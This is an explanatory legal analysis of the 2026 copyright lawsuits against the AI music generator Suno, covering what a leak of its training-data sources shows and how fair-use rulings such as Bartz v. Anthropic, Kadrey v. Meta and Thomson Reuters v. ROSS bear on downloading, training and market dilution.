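Round Hill Music, which owns or controls rights in thousands of songs, sued Suno in California on 17 August over an initial list of 500 compositions. It also sued Bright Data for allegedly supplying the tools that Suno used. Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill is suing Suno and Anthropic for up to $1B apiece* reports that, according to Round Hill, Bright Data's role was not publicly known until 404 Media's article appeared. This part of the leak therefore gave Round Hill new evidence, which pointed to a second defendant. Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round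 Hill’s Suno and Anthropic lawsuits* notes that Round Hill also uses the figures for the "youtube_music" dataset.

Two weeks later, the same lead lawyer, Richard Busch, filed a similar case for Gerencia 360 Music, a California company that specialises in regional Mexican music. Gerencia's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) cites 404 Media but goes further than the article in at least two places. Gerencia says public sources show that Suno used Bright Data's proxies to scrape YouTube Music, Deezer and Genius, whereas 404 Media connected the proxies only with YouTube. Gerencia also says Suno took the company's works from services such as Spotify, SoundCloud and Tidal, none of which appears among the leaked datasets.

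Gerencia may also have trouble showing that Suno copied its particular songs. It argues that a collection of essentially all the music on the open internet must include them, and that many appear in the datasets that The Atlantic made searchable. The first argument is reasonable for well-known songs. The second is weaker because the search tool doesn't show which companies used a dataset, and without song titles, the leak can't show whether Suno did. A judge may let the case proceed on these allegations, but Gerencia would need something like the labels' fingerprint scan to prove them.

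The leak may also make the claim against Bright Data look stronger than it is. Gerencia alleges that the services Bright Data provided to Suno "are only good for copyright infringement", wording presumably chosen with *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984) in mind. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of a video recorder liable for its customers' copying because the machine had substantial lawful uses. Proxies have lawful uses too. Gerencia's own complaint mentions two earlier cases in which a California court found that Bright Data had not breached the terms of X or Meta by scraping public data. Code showing that Suno used the proxies is useful evidence, but it doesn't show what Bright Data knew about the music Suno was downloading.

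Reservoir, another music publisher, followed on 21 October with a suit over 1,050 compositions. PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026) reports that the complaint cites Suno's 2024 answer for the breadth of the training data. Reservoir alleges that Suno used Bright Data's tools to get past logins, paywalls and defences against bots on streaming and lyrics platforms. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Bright Data sued again by Blurred Lines lawyer Richard Busch* traces public knowledge of Bright Data's role to the leak. But 404 Media's reporting on the proxies concerned YouTube, so Reservoir will need other evidence for lyrics sites and paywalled services.

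### Jamendo's missing evidence

Jamendo's lawsuit is a good test of how much the leak could help a claimant that had not inspected Suno's data. Jamendo sued Suno in Massachusetts on 29 June 2026, sixteen days before the leak became public. Its case centred on the MTG-Jamendo Dataset, a collection of songs Jamendo created around 2019 with the Music Technology Group, a research team at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. Researchers could download the dataset freely, but according to a notice on its web page, commercial use required Jamendo's written permission.

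Jamendo had little direct evidence that Suno had used its catalogue. According to Llama Group's *Jamendo calls for legal support to require answers from Nvidia and Suno*, members of Jamendo's community alerted it in late 2024 to online articles suggesting that Suno had trained on the catalogue. Jamendo's *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) alleges "upon information and belief" that Suno copied audio tracks, the standard phrase for something a party believes but does not know at first hand.

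The leak then supplied a figure of 3,726 hours for a dataset called "jamendo". A copy of the research dataset's documentation at Ecosyste.ms lists 55,701 tracks longer than 30 seconds. Dividing the leaked hours by that number of tracks gives an average of four minutes and one second. That is a plausible song length, but it doesn't prove much alone, since most collections of songs would have a similar average.

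The dataset's file size provides a better check on the leaked figure. *The MTG-Jamendo dataset for music auto-tagging*, a page introducing the collection, says the audio consists of full songs in MP3 format at 320 kilobits per second. An hour of music at that rate takes up 144 megabytes. Create with AI's *The MTG-Jamendo Dataset* gives the total size of the audio as 508 gigabytes, which is about 3,530 hours. If those are binary gigabytes, a slightly larger unit that many computers use, the total is about 3,790 hours. The leaked figure lies between these two estimates.

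This close match suggests that Suno downloaded the ready-made research dataset. Jamendo's whole catalogue has more than 500,000 tracks, or over 33,000 hours of music at four minutes each. Suno could have scraped about a ninth of the catalogue and reached nearly the same total by chance, but downloading the dataset is the simpler explanation.

Jamendo would still have needed more evidence, because a matching total doesn't identify the tracks and the label in Suno's code doesn't mention the Barcelona group. Create with AI also describes a mixture of licences, only some of which rule out commercial use, so Suno might have had permission to use certain tracks commercially. Jamendo would have needed to check the licence for each recording it sued over and its own right to sue. Even so, the leak gave it a specific reason to ask for the contents of one named dataset.

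No court considered the match. Jamendo amended its complaint in late July and withdrew the case on 13 August, according to Music Business Worldwide. In its notice, Jamendo gave no reason and did not mention a settlement. It withdrew "without prejudice", so it can bring the same claims again.

### Artists' lawsuits and the Munich judgment

The independent artists led by Tony Justice have so far relied on evidence other than the leak. Loeb & Loeb report that their complaint rested on alleged downloads from YouTube, about 100 examples of Suno's outputs, and comments by Suno's chief executive about its ability to imitate real artists. In August 2026 the judge allowed the federal claims to proceed even though the examples resembled other people's songs, reasoning that the artists did not yet have to produce a copy of one of their own. Loeb & Loeb do not mention the leak in their account of the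 decision. The artists can now seek a search of Suno's training data for their own recordings, which would help them more than a count of hours.

The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and several other musicians have brought a separate proposed class action in Massachusetts. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that they accuse Suno of extracting and exploiting musicians' identifying attributes. The leaked list of sources does little to prove this accusation. The code that searched for a cappella recordings could be more relevant because it suggests that Suno wanted isolated voices, but it would not show that Suno used Isbell's.

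The leak came too late to shape GEMA's claim against Suno, which was filed on 21 January 2025 (Simmons & Simmons, *GEMA v Suno AI*, 2026). GEMA won the case in Munich on 31 July 2026, sixteen days after 404 Media's article. It relied mainly on Suno's output. *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) reports that GEMA showed it could reproduce protected songs by prompting the service. The songs in the case included Alphaville's "Forever Young" and Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". The court rejected Suno's argument that its model had only learned patterns.

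According to CMS's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Case Tracker*, the court held that storing the songs in the model infringed the right of reproduction, and that giving them to users infringed the separate right of making them available to the public. The court also found that Suno had used the songs in training, including by stream ripping. The leak could in principle have supported the finding about training, but Suno's use of YouTube was public well before July. The judgment isn't final.

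Universal and Sony can't simply reuse GEMA's method in Massachusetts, because they are suing over recordings, which US copyright law doesn't protect against imitation. GEMA represents songwriters and publishers, whose rights cover melodies and lyrics, so an output that repeats them can itself infringe. For the labels, a similar-sounding output is only evidence of what Suno copied. They have also had the results of the fingerprint scan since January 2026.

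## Fair use and the way the copies were obtained

Even if a judge accepts that training a music model on copyrighted recordings is fair use, Suno would still have to answer the labels' complaint that it first saved the recordings from YouTube without permission. Suno admits that it used YT-DLP to get audio from YouTube. The disagreement is over whether the way a company gets its copies affects its right to train on them.

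In June 2025 a judge in California ruled that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, could train on books without permission, but that fair use did not cover its library of pirated books. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) explains that the labels added the stream-ripping claim because this ruling would strengthen their case if Suno, too, had started with pirated copies.

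### Piracy, broken terms and circumvention

The labels call stream ripping a "notorious method of music piracy". The word "piracy" can cover three kinds of conduct with different legal consequences.

Copying from a pirate source means downloading a copy that somebody else made or shared unlawfully. Anthropic did this when it downloaded books from Library Genesis, a website that offers millions of them without the publishers' consent. An artist's official YouTube channel isn't a pirate source, because the labels put the recordings there themselves.

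YouTube's terms forbid users to download videos without permission, but those terms are a contract between YouTube and its users, so the labels ordinarily can't sue over a breach. A breach also isn't automatically copyright infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that players who used bots in a video game had broken their contract with its maker without infringing its copyright. Unlike the ban on bots, YouTube's rule concerns copying, so Suno can't claim that YouTube gave it permission, but fair use is a defense for copying without permission.

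Section 1201 of the Copyright Act separately prohibits circumvention, which means getting past a technical measure that protects a work. The labels say Suno did this by defeating YouTube's rolling cipher. Even if they are right, Suno wouldn't automatically lose its fair use defence to the copying claim, because section 1201(c)(1) preserves defences to infringement, including fair use.

Lawsuits often combine these accusations. *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (Hong, 2026) describes a complaint in which two music publishers accuse Anthropic of taking lyrics and sheet music from pirate libraries and of scraping the licensed lyrics site Musixmatch in breach of its user agreement. A judge could find the piracy accusation serious but the scraping accusation irrelevant to copyright.

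Section 107, which sets out the four fair use factors, doesn't mention any of this conduct or require the copier to start with a lawful copy. Congress did write such a condition into other sections, such as Section 109, which lets people resell a copy only if it was "lawfully made". The labels therefore need to show either that Suno's conduct weighs against fair use under one of the factors or that the download was a separate use without a good justification.

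### Purpose and good faith

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new, with a further purpose or different character, instead of merely replacing the original. The Supreme Court adopted the term in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman".

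The Court narrowed that idea in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). The photographer Lynn Goldsmith took a portrait of Prince in 1981, and Andy Warhol used it to make a series of silkscreens. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them for a magazine cover for $10,000. The Court considered only that licence, not whether Warhol had been entitled to make the pictures. Goldsmith also sold photographs of Prince to magazines, so the foundation had used her work commercially for much the same purpose as she did. A new style and message weren't enough to win the first factor, because a copier whose purpose overlaps that closely with the original's needs some other justification.

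*Warhol* helps the labels because it lets them ask a judge to examine each use of a recording separately, including the download, and because it makes novelty alone a weak justification for a commercial product. But Suno can also use it, since a judge who looks at the specific use may conclude that analysing audio to build a model is nothing like releasing a record.

Suno's best precedent on good faith is *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google copied about 11,500 lines of Oracle's Java code into Android, its phone software, after talks about a licence failed. The Supreme Court found the copying fair because Google had taken what programmers needed to use their existing skills on a new platform. Oracle argued that Google had acted in bad faith and that this should weigh against fair use. The Court doubted that bad faith has any role in fair use, remarking that copyright is "not a privilege reserved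 for the well-behaved", but it didn't rule out considering it.

An older Supreme Court case, *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), supports the opposite view. The Nation magazine had printed excerpts from a stolen manuscript of Gerald Ford's memoirs shortly before another magazine was due to publish an authorised extract. The Court counted The Nation's knowing use of a stolen manuscript against it. The First Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Saylor in Massachusetts, followed this approach in *Núñez v. Caribbean International News* (2000), where it counted in a newspaper's favour that the paper had obtained some photographs lawfully.

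Saylor could therefore give some weight to Suno's conduct, but after *Google v. Oracle* bad conduct alone is unlikely to decide the case. The labels also cite Antonio Rodriguez, an early investor in Suno, who told Rolling Stone that the company "needed to make this product without the constraints" of deals with labels. Music Business Worldwide's *Inspired by Anthropic's $1.5B book piracy payout, record labels accuse Suno* (2025) reports that the labels take "constraints" to mean ordinary copyright rules. That reading is plausible, but Rodriguez was explaining why he invested and might have meant only the terms that labels demand.

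### Bartz v. Anthropic

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had copied to train Claude. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled on Anthropic's request for summary judgment. He wrote that the company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections, and had later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. Anthropic kept the files in a central library and chose sets of them for training.

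Alsup considered the training, the scanning and the pirated library separately, and found only the first two fair:

- Training Claude was fair use. In words that Hong quotes, he called its purpose "quintessentially transformative" and compared the model to a reader who aspires to write. The authors hadn't alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books.
- Scanning the purchased books was also fair use. Anthropic had paid for each copy, replaced it with a digital one and didn't distribute the files outside the company.
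- Building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. BakerHostetler's *Bartz v. Anthropic* quotes Alsup's finding that Anthropic "had no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library".

Anthropic had argued that it downloaded the pirated books to train Claude, so fair use should cover the downloads as well as the training. Alsup disagreed because the company had kept books it had decided never to use for training, or never to use again. It wanted a general-purpose library, and the pirated copies saved it the cost of buying one. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reported that the claims over those copies would go to trial, but Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

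In *Bartz*, Alsup didn't limit his finding on training to the books that Anthropic had bought, but he left Anthropic liable for acquiring and keeping the pirated copies. Complete Music Update goes further than the ruling when it summarises *Bartz* as allowing training only if a company starts with legitimately sourced copies. If Saylor followed Alsup exactly, Suno could win on training and still lose on the downloads.

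Alsup did make a broader remark that helps the labels more. He doubted that a company could ever justify taking copies from pirate sites when it could have bought them or found them lawfully elsewhere, even if it immediately used them for a transformative purpose and then discarded them. But he added that he didn't need that rule to decide the case, so other judges can treat it as an opinion expressed in passing.

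### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days later another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled on similar facts in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for using their books to train its Llama models. Meta had considered licensing books but downloaded them from pirate libraries instead. Chhabria found the training highly transformative and ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors hadn't produced evidence of harm to the market for their books.

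The authors had also argued that Meta couldn't claim fair use unless it had started from an authorised copy. Chhabria rejected this as an automatic rule. He agreed that downloading is a different use from training, but said he had to consider the download in light of its ultimate purpose, training Llama. Because that training was transformative, he found that the download had a transformative purpose too.

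He saw two ways the pirate source might still matter. It could be evidence of bad faith, though he noted that the law on this was unsettled after *Google v. Oracle*. It could also matter if Meta's downloads had helped the pirate libraries survive, for example by bringing them money or adding to their capacity to distribute books. The authors hadn't offered evidence of this.

The labels would have trouble making that second argument about YouTube, a licensed service on which they choose to publish. YT-DLP also differs from BitTorrent, the file-sharing system Meta used, because it only downloads files. People who download a file through BitTorrent often upload pieces of it to others at the same time, and Chhabria left a claim about such uploading for later.

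Alsup and Chhabria agreed that training on pirated copies can be fair use, but they disagreed about whether the training purpose can also excuse the download. Alsup's decision depended partly on what Anthropic did with its library, so a judge might reconcile the two rulings by asking whether a company collected files only for training or also kept them for other purposes.

### Rulings since June 2025

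US courts appear to have decided whether training was fair use in only one other dispute, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. ROSS, a start-up, built an AI search engine for lawyers. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, accused it of copying headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors write. A trial judge ruled against ROSS in February 2025. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes the ruling as the first US decision on fair use and AI training data.

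The Third Circuit upheld that ruling on 29 September 2026, in the first appeals court decision on the subject. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for ROSS, each with a legal question and several passages from judges' opinions. It used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, and ROSS trained its program on the memos. The trial judge had found that 2,243 headnotes were so close to the questions that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. The appeals court held that the copying wasn't fair use, because ROSS used the headnotes for a purpose highly similar to Westlaw's and wanted to compete directly with it.

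Suno can distinguish the case. ROSS's program didn't generate anything new, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this wasn't a generative AI case. But ROSS's users never saw the copied headnotes, only passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns. ROSS lost anyway, which makes it harder for Suno to argue that copies the public never hears are harmless.

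Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters also accused ROSS of bad faith for obtaining the material through a third party after failing to get a licence. Montgomery-Reeves summarised the reasons for the decision as competition and similar purpose, and did not include how ROSS obtained the headnotes.

In April 2026 the Third Circuit decided a case about UpCodes, a website that republishes technical standards that governments have made part of their building codes. The case didn't involve AI training, but it shows how much purpose can matter. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2026), the court found this use transformative even though UpCodes copied the standards word for word, because it served the distinct purpose of telling people what the law is. ROSS relied on that decision but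 admitted at its own hearing that, "at some level", its product and Westlaw's were the same to a user.

The *ROSS* decision may not be final. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court* (2026) says the company intends to seek review. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges erred on the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. That criticism matters less to Suno, because a song can be performed in many ways.

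*Concord v. Anthropic* is the pending case closest to Suno's. Universal's publishing arm, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused them a preliminary injunction without deciding fair use. She wrote that the publishers were asking her to define a licensing market while the "threshold question of fair use remains unsettled" (Brittain, 2025). A year later the publishers asked for summary judgment over the lyrics to 499 songs (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic asked for summary judgment in its own favor. It argues that training on lyrics is fair use and that users are responsible when Claude reproduces them (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

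PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) reports the publishers' argument that Anthropic defeated its own defence by saying it had no particular need for their lyrics. The labels could make the same argument against Suno, which trained on tens of millions of recordings and could probably have managed without any one of them. *Warhol* gives the argument some support, since a copier whose purpose overlaps with the owner's has to justify the copying. But if being able to do without a work ruled out fair use, hardly any large-scale training could be fair, because almost every item in a large dataset is dispensable. A judge who finds training transformative is unlikely to accept that conclusion.

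Lee's view is hard to predict. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported that she seemed open to Anthropic's defence at a daylong hearing on 21 October 2026. Nine days later she called its arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She had not ruled by early December. On 4 November, a federal judge in California dismissed publishers' claims in a separate case over lyrics from more than 20,000 songs but let them amend their complaint, Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports.

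The other major test is a group of cases against OpenAI in New York, where summary judgment motions are pending. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), an article from the technology trade body CCIA, calls these cases the "latest and most important opportunity" to resolve the dispute. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in a brief opposing OpenAI that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. In February, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment trial gets pushed back in Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2026) listed upcoming motions in cases against Stability AI and NVIDIA, but warned that most such schedules had already slipped at least once.

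Developers of generative AI have won both rulings on whether training their models was fair use, while a company with a non-generative product has lost on summary judgment and again on appeal. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that Alsup and Chhabria decided only the facts before them. No appeals court has chosen between their approaches to pirated copies. None of these decisions binds Saylor, and the First Circuit has not yet ruled on AI training.

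### Do Suno's downloads need their own excuse?

The labels' argument that Suno is liable even if training is fair has three premises:

1. Suno acquired the recordings unlawfully, by ripping them from YouTube.
2. Each download made a copy, separate from the copies that Suno made later during training.
3. The download had no fair purpose of its own, because it only gave Suno free copies of recordings that it should have paid for.

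The first premise can easily become circular. If "unlawfully" means "in breach of the labels' copyright", then the download was unlawful only if it wasn't fair use, and the labels are trying to prove that it wasn't. They therefore need to show a separate legal wrong. There was one in Anthropic's case because the people who ran the pirate libraries had no right to share the books, whereas YouTube had the right to stream the labels' recordings. The labels can still allege circumvention, which Suno denies, and breach of YouTube's terms, which is a weak basis for a copyright claim by someone who isn't a party to the contract.

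The labels could instead argue that Suno never had an authorised copy. In *Atari Games v. Nintendo* (1992), Atari's lawyers had obtained Nintendo's program from the Copyright Office by falsely saying they needed it for a lawsuit. The appeals court held that a company must possess an authorised copy before it can plead fair use. YouTube gave Suno permission to listen to recordings but not to keep copies. However, the Ninth Circuit, whose law the *Atari* court was applying, later treated that decision as an example of the general principle of good faith, which *Google v. Oracle* has since weakened. Chhabria also refused to require an authorised copy. *Atari* can support the labels' case, but they probably can't win with it alone.

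The second premise is strong. Copyright owners control each act of reproduction, and according to the labels, Suno's training involved several. Even Chhabria accepted that downloading and training are different uses. The labels still need the third premise, because a separate copy can serve the same purpose as the copies that follow it.

That premise is harder to prove against Suno than against Anthropic. Suno admits that it collected audio from YouTube as training data, but nobody has published evidence that it also kept the recordings as a general library. The leaked code mostly supports Suno on this point. 404 Media described datasets that Suno had created, a filter for non-music and searches for isolated vocals, which all suggest that Suno was gathering material to train a model.

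The labels' experts might have found something different when they inspected the data. They could look for recordings that Suno had rejected for training but kept anyway, or had used for other business purposes. The fact that Suno still had its training data in 2025 wouldn't prove much, because a company must preserve relevant evidence once somebody sues it.

If there was no general library, the labels would need to rely on Alsup's broader remark about copies that a company could have bought. That remark might apply here. American shops sell downloads for roughly a dollar each, so 20 million recordings would have cost about $20 million. Suno had raised $125 million by the time the labels filed their proposed complaint in 2025, so it could have afforded them. However, the shops' terms might not have allowed it to train on the recordings.

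Suno argues that the downloading and the training should be judged together. In its October answer, which PayAuthors summarises, Suno says that any copying happened in a back-end process invisible to the public and served to make a new product, and that the files were publicly available. From this it concludes that the downloads share the fair purpose of the training.

*Kadrey* and the older cases on intermediate copies are good authority for treating the process as a single whole. In the older cases, however, the company usually began with a lawful copy. Accolade bought the Sega games it took apart, and Google scanned books that belonged to libraries. Suno did not begin with a lawful copy of the audio it ripped from streams. *ROSS* also shows that keeping copies out of public view isn't enough if the finished product competes with the source.

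The claim that the files were publicly available helps Suno only somewhat. It distinguishes Suno from The Nation, which used a stolen manuscript before publication, and it weakens any accusation of theft. But almost every commercial recording is publicly available in some sense, and owners keep their rights after publication. The leaked references to Bright Data's proxies also suggest that Suno didn't expect YouTube to approve of its downloads, although a judge may give that little weight after *Google v. Oracle*.

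Whether Suno made a new product depends on whether a judge focuses on its songs, which entertain listeners as the original recordings do, or on its extraction of musical patterns to build a tool, which is a quite different purpose. Music Business Worldwide notes that Suno relies on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but that the reasoning in those book cases may not fully apply to music. The labels say Suno's outputs compete with the recordings it copied, so market harm is also likely to be very important.

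Suno has the somewhat stronger argument on the public facts, as long as it collected recordings only for training and a judge finds that training is fair use. Evidence that Suno built a general library of recordings, or a finding that it bypassed an access control, would considerably strengthen the labels' position.

### Four kinds of source in the leak

The sources named in the leak differ in what they allow people to do.

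If Suno copied a song that anyone can stream free on an official YouTube channel, it didn't take the song from a pirate, because the channel has permission to offer it. Saving the song breaks YouTube's terms, though, and may involve circumvention. Chhabria's approach would let Suno rely on its training purpose, but Alsup's broader remark might not, since Suno could have bought the same recording elsewhere. This situation matters most to Universal and Sony because they say that many, if not all, of the copyrighted recordings in the training data came from YouTube.

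Suno's position would be worse if it copied full Deezer tracks that require a subscription. Deezer also has permission to stream the music, but Suno would have had to use a paid account for something the subscription didn't cover, or get around the paywall. Either would be stronger evidence of bad faith than downloading a free video. If Suno took only the free previews, this argument wouldn't apply, and Suno would have copied much less of each song.

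Pond5 sells licences to use its tracks, for example in a film. If Suno took a track without paying, it avoided the ordinary price of a product on sale to businesses like itself. That is closer to Alsup's objection than the YouTube example is, even though Pond5 isn't a pirate source. If Suno did buy a licence, the dispute would be over whether the licence's wording covered training.

The problem with the research dataset from Jamendo is what Suno did with the files. Suno wouldn't have needed to deceive anybody or get past a barrier to download them, but it would have ignored the notice that required written permission for commercial use. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an appeals court held that someone who breaks the conditions of a free public licence can be liable for copyright infringement, not just for breach of contract. Suno would then have to rely on fair use. The notice wouldn't defeat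 that defence, because the Supreme Court said in *Campbell* that an otherwise fair use needs no permission. Jamendo could still cite the notice as evidence that it distinguished research from commercial use and expected businesses to ask for permission.

A judge who cares most about piracy would find little to object to in any of these examples. If the judge instead asks whether the company avoided paying, Pond5 and the subscription version of Deezer would be the most objectionable, but neither is likely to account for many of the recordings in the labels' suits.

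### Copyright misuse and unclean hands

Suno also raises two defences based on the allegation that the labels are using their copyrights to extend a monopoly over music, according to PayAuthors.

The leading case on copyright misuse is *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990). A software company had made its customers promise not to develop competing programs for 99 years. The Fourth Circuit refused to let it enforce its copyright, even against a competitor that hadn't made that promise, because the company had tried to use its copyright to control something the copyright didn't cover.

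The labels have conceded that they don't currently claim Suno's songs infringe. Suno can therefore argue that the labels are using a complaint about training copies to suppress lawful music that competes with theirs.

The labels can answer that copyright exists to let owners sue over unauthorised copies. The reproduction right covers copies made inside a company, and a lawsuit doesn't become misuse just because it would also hinder a competitor. In *Data General v. Grumman* (1994), the First Circuit held that an owner's wish to exclude others from its copyrighted work is a presumptively valid business reason, even when excluding them limits competition. Suno would need to show something comparable to the 99-year promise, such as an agreement among the labels not to license AI companies. Warner's deal with Suno, and Universal's and Warner's deals with Udio, would make a blanket refusal hard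 to prove. The First Circuit also noted in *García-Goyco v. Law Environmental Consultants* (2005) that it had not yet recognised misuse as a defence to copyright infringement.

Unclean hands is an older and broader principle, under which a court may refuse to help someone who has acted wrongly in the matter at issue. The wrongdoing must relate directly to the claim, so a general history of aggressive business practices wouldn't be enough. The defense traditionally applies to equitable remedies such as injunctions, which a judge has discretion to refuse, so even if Suno proved it, the labels could argue that they were still entitled to damages.

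## Fair use and harm to the market for music

The labels' best answer to Suno's fair use defence is probably the fourth factor in section 107, the use's effect on "the potential market for or value of" the copied work. In *Harper & Row* the Supreme Court called this the most important factor, though in *Campbell* it told judges to weigh all four together. The Court also said in *Campbell* that defendants would struggle without favourable evidence about the relevant markets, because they have to prove fair use.

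Judges consider both the harm from the defendant's own copying and what would happen if everyone copied the same way. That rule matters in a case about tens of millions of recordings because leaving out any one of them would hardly have changed Suno's model.

### Substitution, lost fees and dilution

Direct substitution happens when someone uses an AI output in place of a particular recording. An advertising agency that wants 1950s rock and roll could pay Universal for "Johnny B. Goode", or it could generate something with a similar feel for the price of a subscription. UMG and Sony Music say in their amended complaint that potential licensees could get a soundalike "at virtually no cost".

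Lost licence fees are what Suno would have paid for permission to train on the recordings. If Suno had asked to train on Chuck Berry's record, Universal could have quoted a price.

Market dilution doesn't require an output to resemble a particular recording. A listener who wants quiet piano music for studying may be happy with any of thousands of tracks, and each generated track on the playlist takes plays from one that a pianist recorded.

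Music is especially vulnerable to dilution because of how streaming services pay for it. Most put part of their revenue into a pool and divide it roughly in proportion to streams. Suppose $1 million covers 100 million streams, or one cent each. If subscribers play AI-made songs another 2 million times and revenue stays the same, each stream earns about 0.98 cents. A recording with a million streams then earns about $9,800 instead of $10,000, even though it has lost no listeners. The labels quote a 2024 open letter in which more than 200 artists warned of this effect on royalty pools.

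### Why a soundalike doesn't infringe a recording

Section 114(b) lets anyone imitate a recording, provided none of the sounds in the imitation are taken from the original. The owner's rights cover copies that "directly or indirectly recapture the actual sounds fixed in the recording", but not a recording that consists entirely of "an independent fixation of other sounds". Fixation means capturing sounds in a lasting form, such as a tape or computer file.

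Soundalikes competed with performers long before AI. After Bette Midler turned down a Ford commercial, the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. Copyright gave Midler no claim over the imitation, but in *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court let her sue under California law for the use of her vocal identity.

The rule helps Suno because it means that most of the songs its users generate don't infringe the labels' copyrights. Suno can argue that copyright law doesn't protect the labels from losing business to songs that don't infringe. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit accepted that Accolade's games might reduce Sega's sales, but treated this as legitimate competition.

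The same rule explains why the labels rely so heavily on the fourth factor. Since they aren't currently suing over Suno's outputs, they have to cite competition from those outputs as a reason that copying the recordings for training was unfair.

The labels can point out that section 114(b) limits an owner's rights over imitations, not over copies of the original audio, and that section 107 doesn't require a competing work to infringe for its effect on the market to count. Suno copied the recordings, whereas a tribute band learns by listening. That is a good reading of the statute's words. But Congress chose to let people imitate recordings, and a judge may hesitate to let the labels use the fourth factor to suppress those imitations.

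The labels could still get around section 114(b) if they find outputs that recapture parts of their recordings. Their most suggestive example is a Suno output called "Rains of Castamere", which opens with CashMoneyAP's producer tag even though the prompt didn't mention him. Producer tags are audio signatures that appear at the start of many hip-hop tracks. Section 114(b) wouldn't protect the output if the model reproduced the original audio, but it probably would if the model synthesised a new tag that sounds the same. The distinction is hard to apply to a neural network, which doesn't play back stored clips in the ordinary way but can reproduce some of its training data very closely.

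### How *Kadrey* and *Bartz* treated dilution

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Chhabria considered all three kinds of harm to the authors' books. He found no direct substitution, because there was no evidence that Meta's models could reproduce more than about 50 words of a book, according to Mondaq's *From Input to Impact*. He rejected the argument about lost licence fees as circular. But he thought dilution was a serious threat and expected it to defeat fair use in many AI training cases.

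Meta still won, because the authors had barely argued dilution and had no evidence of it, while Meta's expert analysis found that its models hadn't affected the authors' sales. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) notes that Chhabria had repeatedly asked at the hearing whether AI-generated content could flood the market. He answered that question in detail in his opinion, but since the authors lost, other judges can treat his answer as advice about future cases.

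Chhabria said he had wanted evidence on whether the model could produce books that would compete with the authors' and how much those books would reduce sales. He had also wanted to see how that damage would compare with the damage from a model whose developer hadn't been free to copy the authors' books.

The labels could answer the question about competing works more easily than the authors could, because Suno is much closer to producing a releasable song than a chatbot is to producing a publishable novel. Suno has generated songs of up to four minutes since May 2024 and advertises "radio-quality music". It also lets paying subscribers release their songs on services such as Spotify and Apple Music, which carry the labels' recordings.

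The comparison with a model trained on other material is harder. Suno could argue that a generator trained only on stock music and willing artists' recordings would flood streaming services just as quickly. The labels say Suno needed popular recordings to make convincing music. That is plausible, but they would need an expert to show how much worse the model would be without those recordings. Showing that AI music in general reduces their income isn't enough.

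Chhabria also expected dilution to hurt famous authors less than unknown ones, because readers look for famous authors by name. The same is probably true of music. People who want to hear Chuck Berry won't often accept a generated song instead, but somebody choosing background music for a café might. The labels sued over some of the best-known recordings, which dilution may harm least. Their case would be stronger for newer artists who depend on playlists and recommendations to find an audience.

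Alsup had rejected a similar argument in *Bartz*, where the authors said that training Claude would lead to an explosion of works competing with theirs. He replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well could have the same result, and that copyright doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition. IPWatchdog's *Training Data on Trial* (2025) reports that the authors also had no empirical proof that Claude had displaced sales of their books.

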